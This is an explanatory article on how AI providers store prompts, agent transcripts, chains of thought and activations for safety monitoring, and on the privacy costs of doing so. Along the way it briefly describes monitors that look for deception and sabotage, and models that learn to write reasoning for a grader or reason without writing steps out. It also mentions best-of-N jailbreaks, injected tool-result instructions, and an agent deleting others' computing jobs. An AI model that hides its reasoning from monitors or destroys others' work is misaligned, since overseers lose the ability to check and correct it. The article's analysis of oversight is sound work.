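# The privacy costs of keeping AI activations and agent transcripts for safety monitoring

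## What safety monitors record and how long it is kept

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own computers and sell access to them, so they can inspect every request. They do so partly to catch people who want a model's help with something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems, and partly to catch the model itself when it deceives a user or oversteps its instructions. Automated systems called monitors do this work. Depending on its design, a monitor examines the text a customer sends, the text the model writes, the actions the model takes in other software, or the numbers the model computes internally.

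People disagree about what should happen to this material after the inspection. A provider that keeps it can look across weeks of requests and find harm that no single request shows. But it then holds medical letters, contracts and source code that a thief could copy, a court could demand, or the company could later use for something else. Some people conclude that the provider should keep records anyway, others that it should keep as little as it can, and others that customers should hold the records while automated systems read them. To judge between these positions, one needs to know what a "record" is, which can be anything from a single number to more than a hundred gigabytes of data.

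### One task from start to finish

A medical clinic might use an AI agent to handle appointment requests. An agent is a language model that can use tools several times in a row without a person's approval. Here the tools are the clinic's mailbox and calendar. A patient might write that her chest pain has come back since she changed her heart medicine, and ask to see the doctor on Thursday.

The clinic's software starts the task by sending the model a prompt, which contains the clinic's standing instructions and a description of the tools. This text is the first thing the provider could keep. Software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, about four characters each in English. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to mix in information from earlier tokens, and outputs a new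 list of the same length. These lists are called activations, or hidden states, and their length is the model's width. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Activations can contain personal information about a user, even though a person cannot read them directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate activations into sentences. These sentences included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context.

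Each layer also computes two lists from its activations, the keys and the values, which the model uses whenever it processes a later token. Recalculating them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software saves them in a key/value cache.

Before the agent acts, it writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. It might note that chest pain after a change of medicine could be urgent, that Thursday may be too late, and that it should look for a slot today. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a working memory. While the model processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only after the model writes it down. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. In OpenAI's *Evaluating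 chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a study with 24 test environments, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

The chain of thought is a distinct kind of record because it contains a guess about the patient's heart that she never wrote. Like the patient, the clinic may not see it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend that developers publish these texts because publication would pressure them to clean up the reasoning.

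Next the agent issues a tool call, a short structured request to search the mailbox, and receives a tool result, which is the full text of the patient's email. It then makes a second call to the calendar. The result may list the free slots and the names of patients booked in neighbouring slots, who have never had any contact with the agent. The agent books a slot and writes a confirmation. The agent transcript is the full sequence of instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

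Meanwhile, a monitor has produced a score, say 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of cyber misuse. A score that low would normally lead to no further action. A high score could lead a human reviewer to open the transcript and write a note, perhaps "false alarm, patient asking about dosage", which adds another record about the patient, in plain English. Opening the transcript can also create a record. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to the company's most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

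### Reading is not storing

The agent cannot work without the machine-generated items in this list, so all of them exist at least briefly. Saving them to disk is a separate decision, and a monitor can often do its job without saved copies.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The formula is σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the function that converts the sum. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A separate language model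 with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token.

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic uses a probe on the model's activations to score every token as the model generates it. To avoid raising an alarm over a single odd token, the system keeps a running average, in which each new value is a weighted mix of the latest score and the previous average. It has to store only that one number between tokens, so it can discard the activations immediately. When the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which reads the text. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the two stages together would have refused 0.05% of queries. This kind of monitoring needs no archive if the harm is visible within one exchange, but it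 cannot detect a customer who tries fifty variants of a question in separate exchanges, because the average restarts from zero each time.

Demand for such monitors is rising because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

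The provider may want to examine the clinic's task a week later with a probe that did not exist at the time. It could use saved activations, or it could save only the text and run it through the same model again. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the key/value cache this way and found that monitors trained on it gave nearly identical results to monitors trained on the live version. They then deliberately degraded the replay by paraphrasing the input, changing the chat formatting or adding a system message. Monitors trained on these altered runs had to predict whether the original run had followed a user's hint or a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. Monitors with the original computations beat the best of the altered versions by at most 0.014 in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect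 ranking scores 1. The study used four mid-sized open models that gave one-token answers with their reasoning switched off, so the gap could be wider for a long agent task.

Replay costs money. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that hidden states come free when the model generates text, while a replay takes another full pass through the model. Still, for a provider that holds both the text and the model, storing activations mostly just saves that computation. Deleting the activations therefore protects the patient very little if her email stays on file, because the provider can regenerate them from it at any time.

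### How much space activations take

Providers have another reason to prefer the text, which is that activations take up far more space. In an illustrative model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes for each number, the activations for one token at one layer take 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB. Across all 80 layers, they take 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, while the token's text takes about 4 bytes. The clinic's booking might run to a few thousand tokens, but an agent that works for hours on a software project can easily reach 100,000.

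| Record | One token | Transcript of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 0.4 MB |
| Activations at one layer | 16 KB | 1.6 GB |
| Activations at all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 131 GB |

The full set of activations is about 330,000 times as large as the text. A provider that handled only a thousand such transcripts a day and kept everything for 30 days would need nearly 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) for the activations and 12 GB for the text. The key/value cache is between the two in size. In many models, groups of attention heads share keys and values. If that sharing cut the cache to an eighth of its full size, the illustrative model would need about 0.33 MB per token, or 33 GB for the long transcript.

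Storing activations is difficult even at the far smaller scale of research projects. The files for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), an academic study of how hidden states change during reasoning, take up about 3 TB, most of it hidden states and data computed from them. Saving the states also slowed generation substantially. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used prompts of up to a million tokens. The full set of long-context activations did not fit into the memory of even a large cluster of AI chips, and training a probe on it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

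Some activations are still small enough to store. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping activations on disk when a probe uses a single layer, and 1.6 GB for one long transcript is little for a company of Google's size. Size is a reason not to save every layer of every request, but a provider could still save one layer of the few transcripts that a monitor has flagged.

### What providers keep by default

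OpenAI's current page about its API, which other companies' software uses to send it requests, describes two kinds of stored data. OpenAI uses the first kind, abuse-monitoring logs, to enforce its usage policies. These logs may contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs", a category that covers monitor scores. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The second kind, application state, is the data a feature needs to continue a task.

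For agents, application state can last longer than abuse-monitoring logs. If the clinic built its assistant on OpenAI's dedicated endpoint for agents (an endpoint is an address to which software sends one type of request), OpenAI would keep the logs for 30 days and the application state until the clinic deleted it. If the clinic used the general Responses endpoint, OpenAI would store the responses for at least 30 days by default, though the clinic could turn this off. When an agent connects to a third party's tool, that party applies its own retention rules to whatever the agent sends it.

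OpenAI does store one product of the model's internal computation, the key/value cache. Its machines may hold these arrays of numbers, called tensors, in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. OpenAI keeps them to improve speed and reduce cost, not for safety. An agent resends its instructions and growing history at every step, and the cache spares the model from processing them again. In OpenAI's example, at the usual rates for its recent models, processing the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has the same 24-hour maximum.

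The cache contains tensors rather than tokens. How far that protects the text depends on whether someone can reconstruct it from the tensors, a technique called inversion. Someone could also use a cruder method, submitting guesses at another person's prompt and watching for the faster or cheaper reply that indicates a match in the cache. OpenAI advises developers to give each of their customers a separate cache key to help prevent this.

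Anthropic similarly deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if a classifier flags something, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score may therefore remain on file for as long as five years after the conversation is deleted, when nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

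Customers with confidential data often ask for zero data retention (ZDR). For its coding tool, Anthropic defines ZDR as processing prompts and responses in real time and not storing them after it returns the response, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic must approve each customer, and it still retains the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements.

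ZDR at OpenAI has similar limits. It keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but OpenAI does not say that it also excludes the derived metadata. The agents endpoint is not eligible for ZDR. If a scan suggests that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI retains the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. OpenAI also still keeps the key/value cache under ZDR. On models that offer a choice of cache, ZDR customers get by default a version that stays in memory and lasts at most an hour, but GPT-5.5 does not offer that version. Both companies can also withhold ordinary ZDR for particular models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it required 30 days' retention for its most capable ones.

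None of these retention policies mentions raw activations, and there is no public evidence that any provider saves them from live traffic for safety monitoring. The closest case is at Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues saved activations to disk to train and test their probes. They used a prepared sample that included real user traffic from which Google had removed personal information, and they do not describe logging activations from the Gemini service itself. However, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's retention policy rules out saving activations from live traffic. OpenAI gives classifier outputs as an example of the derived metadata it may log, but has not published a complete list.

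## The case for letting the provider keep records

The main argument for keeping records is that some misuse does not show in any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters in August 2026. Someone asks a model about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question for ordinary work, so a monitor that gets only one of them has little reason to suspect an attack.

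Other attackers use best-of-N jailbreaking, sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A monitor with the account's history could compare the 300 near-copies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which explains its June 2026 retention rule, lists this technique alongside state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as threats that the company can detect only by analysing many requests together.

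Stolen accounts are probably the most persuasive reason for customers to accept record-keeping, because the customer is the victim. A thief with a company's API key, the password its software uses to reach the model, can turn the model against the company's own systems, staff or clients, and the requests will appear to come from the company. Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's account of its own risks. The blogger points out that any security team would give the same reason for keeping its logs. A provider needs to know how an account usually behaves to notice when it behaves oddly.

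*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic searches these histories. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together for problems across the whole account, a method Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation. This helps to find automated influence operations, for example, where each message may look harmless and the pattern appears only across many messages. In principle a provider could delete the original text as soon as it had the summary, but it would then be hard to check whether the summary was right.

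### Checking a flag

Attacks are rare, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. Among 100,000 exchanges, it would flag the one attack and about 100 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be wrong, so a provider that acted on the flags alone would mostly punish innocent customers.

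The content of a conversation often quickly shows whether a flagged request is misuse. A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from a criminal or from a tester the software's owner has hired, and the rest of the conversation may show which. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves.

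Records can protect users whom a monitor flags. If the provider has deleted the conversation that led to a ban, the user can't cite it in an appeal, and the reviewer must decide from the monitor's score alone. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans.

### Going back to old records

A monitor can only look for what its designers knew about when they built it. When researchers discover a new jailbreak, a provider that has kept the text can run a new classifier over old traffic to find out who has already used it. Anthropic did this in 2026 after it found that it had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months on traffic from contractors who rate the model's answers. A 30-day archive would have helped little, since it would have covered only the last of those months.

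Agents give the provider another reason to keep records. When an agent deletes files, the deletion looks the same whether the agent misread its instructions, followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or meant to do damage. Each cause needs a different fix, and the transcript is the best evidence of which one it was. One of Anthropic's internal agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it because nobody recorded what the agent did.

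### Why the provider should hold them

The arguments so far support keeping records, but a customer could do that too. Supporters of provider custody have further reasons why the company that runs the model should keep them.

One reason to let the provider keep records is that, as Anthropic argues, the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several accounts. Each customer has only its own traffic, so an attacker who splits a job between two unrelated customers' accounts leaves each customer with half the evidence. The provider can combine the halves if something links them, such as a shared payment method or near-identical prompts.

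Another reason for the provider to keep records is that the customer may be the attacker, or an attacker may have taken over the customer's account. Someone who intends to use a model for extortion will not keep an honest log for the provider to inspect, and a thief with an administrator's password might be able to erase the customer's log.

The provider can also use what it learns from one attack to protect everyone else. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company says it disrupted the activity in every case, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. To apply a new probe to old text, investigators need the model to recompute the activations. If the model is closed, only the provider, or a cloud company that hosts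 the model for it, can do that.

These reasons are strongest for anonymous or newly opened accounts and weaker for a large bank or hospital with a negotiated contract, which is unlikely to be running an extortion scheme. Anthropic's main worries with these customers are a stolen key or an agent that goes wrong, and the customers have their own reasons to want to catch both.

### The rule of June 2026

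Anthropic nonetheless applied the argument to those customers. Under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, it would keep every prompt and output from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most capable models at the time, for 30 days on every platform that offered either model. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic reserved the right to extend the rule to later models of similar ability. By November 2026, its *Covered Models* listed six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable.

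The rule affected only organisations with ZDR, including direct customers of Anthropic's API, companies that used its coding tool, and companies that reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Everyone else's data was already being kept. An affected organisation could turn on retention for one workspace, a part of its account with separate settings, and keep ZDR in the others, or it could keep using older models under its existing terms. Microsoft's customers had to open a separate subscription.

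The clinic in the earlier example might have needed to do more than change a setting. In the United States, a health provider needs a business associate agreement with another company before letting it handle patients' records. Anthropic warned that this agreement did not cover workspaces where a customer had simply swapped ZDR for ordinary retention, and told customers not to send patient data through them. To use Claude Code on patient data with the new models, a clinic had to adopt a separate configuration for health data.

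Anthropic presented the rule as a precaution and did not claim that attackers had already abused Mythos 5. The company wrote that the model was a substantial step up in ability and that some of its new skills were as useful to attackers as to anyone else. All the cases in its September threat report involved the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This may mean that the safeguards worked, or that there was little misuse for the retained data to reveal. We cannot determine which from the published cases, because retention began at the same time as the other safeguards.

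### Who could read the data

The June text set fairly tight limits. Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if the company had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. From the start, the rule included a small group of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof access log, and the reviewers' software blocked exporting, copying and downloading. Anthropic would automatically delete the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible organisations could also encrypt the data with keys they controlled and have audit logs of access to it.

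For details, Anthropic referred customers to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls against them. The company published the paper on its Trust Center, its site for security documents.

Several of these limits loosened on paper within weeks. By July Anthropic had rewritten the page, and three of the changes matter to a customer:

- A flag for "potential harm" was now enough for human review, where the June text had required potential serious harm. The new text also introduced the flag with "for example", which leaves room for other grounds.
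- Anthropic could keep data past 30 days if an automated system had flagged it. Under the June wording it had to be part of a safety investigation.
- The sentence about software that blocks copying had gone.

The second change is the most important. An investigation suggests that a person has looked at the case and found a reason to continue, whereas an automated flag may be one of many false alarms. Because Anthropic's limit for flagged text is two years, a mistaken score could extend storage from a month to two years. By October Anthropic had also dropped the reference to the white paper. These edits don't prove that the company's practice changed. The reviewers' software may still block copying, and in November Anthropic's list of covered models still used the narrower exception for safety investigations. But the two current pages differ on when a flagged conversation is deleted.

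In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the decision to keep records "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It added that the decision posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but that it considered retention essential against attacks that span many requests. Within a week, OpenAI declined to follow and previewed a system meant to detect the same patterns without giving itself access to customers' data. In Houze's example, a monitor still needs context from more than one conversation, so OpenAI was objecting to Anthropic's solution rather than its description of the problem. In September, Anthropic changed course for eligible business customers and offered them a way to hold the records themselves.

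### Consumer accounts

People who use Claude through a personal account saw no change in June, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out these periods for its Free, Pro and Max plans:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Chat that the user allows Anthropic to train on | Up to 5 years in training systems, with identifying details removed |
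| Chat flagged as a violation of the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Monitor scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and the data sent with it | 5 years |

Anthropic may keep any chat for longer if the law requires it, to resolve a dispute, or to combat policy violations. It gives no expiry date for an ordinary chat that the user never deletes. A chat about an illness on a personal plan may therefore stay on file for years if the user forgets about it, while a company on standard API terms has its prompts deleted within 30 days. The June rule narrowed that difference by reducing protection for the customers who had the most.

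### Chains of thought and activations

The rule covers prompts and outputs. Many safety researchers also want monitors to have access to chains of thought and activations, mainly to watch the model itself. An agent's actions may look innocent to a monitor that can't see the reasons for them.

Anthropic already monitors its own staff's use of Claude. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's description of its internal monitors, which read the model's reasoning as well as its outputs. They look for deception of the user, sabotage of a task, attempts to weaken security, and attempts by an agent to make itself harder to observe. Further automated stages filter out common false alarms, and researchers then review roughly 50 of the most worrying cases each week.

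Reading a model's reasoning only helps if the model does not learn to write it for an audience, which training can teach by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and an automated grader rewards good attempts. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks good. Anthropic estimated, in a figure quoted by thezvi, that the grader had been exposed to the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company found these leaks after it believed it had removed almost all of them. A probe on activations gives researchers a second source of evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

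A probe only needs access to activations during processing, which is a much smaller demand than storage. But Anthropic's internal monitors work offline, after the model has finished, so the company has to store the reasoning at least until a monitor has read it.

For later investigations, a provider has a stronger reason to store reasoning than activations. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so running the same prompt again would produce a different chain of thought, and the provider could not recover the original if it had deleted it. If the provider keeps the reasoning with the rest of the transcript, it can regenerate the activations from them.

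The case for keeping records also depends on whose they are. Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats, misbehaving insiders and bad training data. That plan covers the company's own research and monitors its own employees and models, so it does not by itself justify keeping an agent's guess about a clinic patient's diagnosis.

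### The suspicion about training

Text from hospitals, banks and software companies would be valuable training material, so a customer might suspect that safety is a pretext for collecting it. When Anthropic launched the rule, it promised not to use the retained data to train Claude models or for purposes unrelated to safety, as the trade publication VKTR reported. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

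The design of the rule makes the denial believable. A company that wanted training data would be unlikely to delete most of it after 30 days, or to apply the rule first to the customers most likely to leave because of it. Anthropic also has a more convenient source of training data in chats from personal plans, whose users can choose to let the company train on them, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. That change does not apply to business services.

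The launch promise still leaves unclear whether Anthropic could train a safety classifier on a customer's flagged conversations. The promise permits safety uses, and Anthropic's classifiers are often Claude models that it has fine-tuned (trained further for one job). A customer would also struggle to check whether such training had happened, because Anthropic describes its access log as a record of what reviewers open, and a training run does not need a reviewer.

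Anthropic makes a weaker promise to consumers. It tells them that it will not use their chats for future training if they turn off the training setting. But according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, the May 2026 version of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. A false alarm can therefore allow Anthropic to use an opted-out user's conversation to improve its models, and can also affect how long Anthropic keeps the conversation.

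## The case for keeping as little as possible

Privacy advocates distrust promises about stored data in large part because of exceptions like the one for flagged chats. A company can also rewrite its terms, change owners or lose control of its servers, and any of these can expose the records it has kept. Nobody can steal, misuse or demand records that the company has deleted. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a general version of this argument in 2016, when he called stored personal data a toxic asset. European data protection authorities enforce a related principle, data minimisation, which allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose.

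People who hold this position object to keeping everyone's records to catch a few people. They can still accept monitoring that runs while the model answers and needs no archive. If one exchange in 100,000 is part of an attack, a provider that keeps everything stores 99,999 harmless exchanges for each one it is looking for. Theft, snooping by employees, court orders and reuse for new purposes have already affected users of chatbots or other online services.

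### Theft

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database accessible on the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but someone else could have copied it first.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse traffic on its website for API customers. The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts or responses. This is metadata, which describes who used a service, when and from where.

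A stolen chat can reveal an illness or a planned merger, and if it contains enough detail, a reader can work out who wrote it even without a name. Stolen metadata usually reveals less, but it includes a name and address, so a fraudster knows whom to write to and which company to impersonate. A thief who has both can match the chats to the names of the people who wrote them.

Short retention limits the damage from a single theft. If records are deleted after 30 days, someone who copies the archive gets a month of conversations instead of years of them. Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays in the system for months and copies new records each day.

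### Employees and contractors

People with legitimate access can also misuse records. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia. They alleged that one of the men had looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, which gave him email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. He left for Saudi Arabia before US authorities could arrest him, and a jury convicted the other man in 2022. The case mostly involved metadata, which is enough to endanger an anonymous critic of a government.

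The access log in Anthropic's June 2026 rule is a sensible defence against this sort of abuse, because an employee who opens 6,000 conversations will leave 6,000 entries. It offers less protection against access that the company itself approves. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full, and rate the replies. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through.

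The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates earlier uses and where the person may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warns in its documentation that its privacy filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have turned on the setting that allows this, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

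OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about the reviewers, and pointed to a help page only after he had published. Two users then filed a proposed class action alleging that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### New uses for old chats

Project Lily is also a case of reuse, because OpenAI took messages people had typed to get an answer and used them to improve its product. The messages did not come from a safety archive, so the case does not show a provider breaking a promise like Anthropic's to use retained data only for safety.

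A promise to use data only for safety could cover a lot. The internal documents that Cox saw describe contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Several lawsuits allege that this tendency in an earlier model contributed to suicides. A company could sincerely call this safety work, even though it would involve hundreds of strangers reading private chats. Unlike deletion, a rule that limits the purpose depends on how the company interprets that purpose.

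### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

Encryption and access logs offer little protection against a court order, because the company has to open the archive itself. The best-documented example began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Other newspapers and some authors brought similar cases. The newspapers complained that OpenAI had copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT gave users the text of articles without payment. Because of the second complaint, users' conversations became evidence, although the users had no part in the dispute.

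On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete the conversation. In June, OpenAI objected that the newspapers had no evidence for this and could sample the tens of billions of other conversations it already kept. Wang thought it was too early to weigh the burden of keeping the logs against the need for them, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an account of the orders by the law firm Duane Morris. She was also concerned that the surviving logs might not be representative.

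The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with ZDR as exempt. OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve for the ZDR customers. It does store Enterprise chats, but the court confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover them.

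The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI said it would continue to store some April to September 2025 user data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

By then the parties were fighting over disclosure. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million from between December 2022 and November 2024, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It told the court that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing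 to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied articles, which would leave fewer than 2,000 conversations that did.

Wang refused to reconsider. In a decision quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam*, she wrote that the newspapers had never conceded that figure and that 20 million was a proportionate number out of tens of billions. Asking for the unrelated chats makes some sense, because nobody can use the matching chats alone to work out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported, and OpenAI complied. Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

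OpenAI removed or masked personal information before it handed over the logs, and its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. A confidentiality order also applies. But the law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thorough the removal was. It also points out that the sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise chats. This is strong evidence for the minimal position, because the conversations people had deleted stayed out of the logs that OpenAI handed over.

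In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered". A company that does not know what it has stored cannot reliably delete it or tell its users how exposed they are.

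In July, the newspapers asked a judge to penalize OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, including chat logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was still open on 2 November 2026. The parties were then waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

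Other providers face the same pressure. OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit. All these logs were ordinary product records, but a court could treat a safety archive the same way. Anthropic's 30-day limit has an exception for legal requirements, so an order as long as the one against OpenAI would have left its archive holding more than 160 days of traffic.

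### Chilling effects

Storing records may also do harm even if nobody ever opens them. People who think they may be watched sometimes avoid things they have every right to do, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For example, a person might not ask a chatbot about an addiction or an abusive partner. In its June 2025 objection, OpenAI argued that users feel freer when they control which conversations it keeps. That is plausible, but OpenAI offered no measurements and had an interest in the outcome.

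In the best-known measurement, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, before and after the June 2013 leaks that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell immediately by a statistically significant amount, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading these articles is legal, so the decline looks like a chilling effect. A clause in a chatbot's privacy policy would probably have a much weaker effect, because the surveillance in Penney's study was by a government and the leaks were front-page news for months.

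There is less evidence of a chilling effect on chatbot use. Total use didn't collapse after the preservation order. OpenAI referred to hundreds of millions of users in June 2025, and ChatGPT had passed 900 million a week by February 2026. But these totals don't show which questions people decided not to ask. Many users may also know too little about companies' practices to be put off. Someone who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. If so, companies that explain their practices more honestly may put more people off, at least at first.

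### Why regulated firms objected

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the June 2026 rule because their duties of confidentiality still apply when they hire a supplier. A law firm may handle a client's privileged documents, and a bank may know about a takeover before the market does. These firms often restrict who may see such material, so even an honest reviewer at Anthropic reading it could be a problem.

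OpenAI told the court in the Times case that companies building on its API rely on its retention policy when they deal with their own customers. For example, a legal research service that has promised its customers to store nothing would break that promise if its model provider started keeping records for 30 days.

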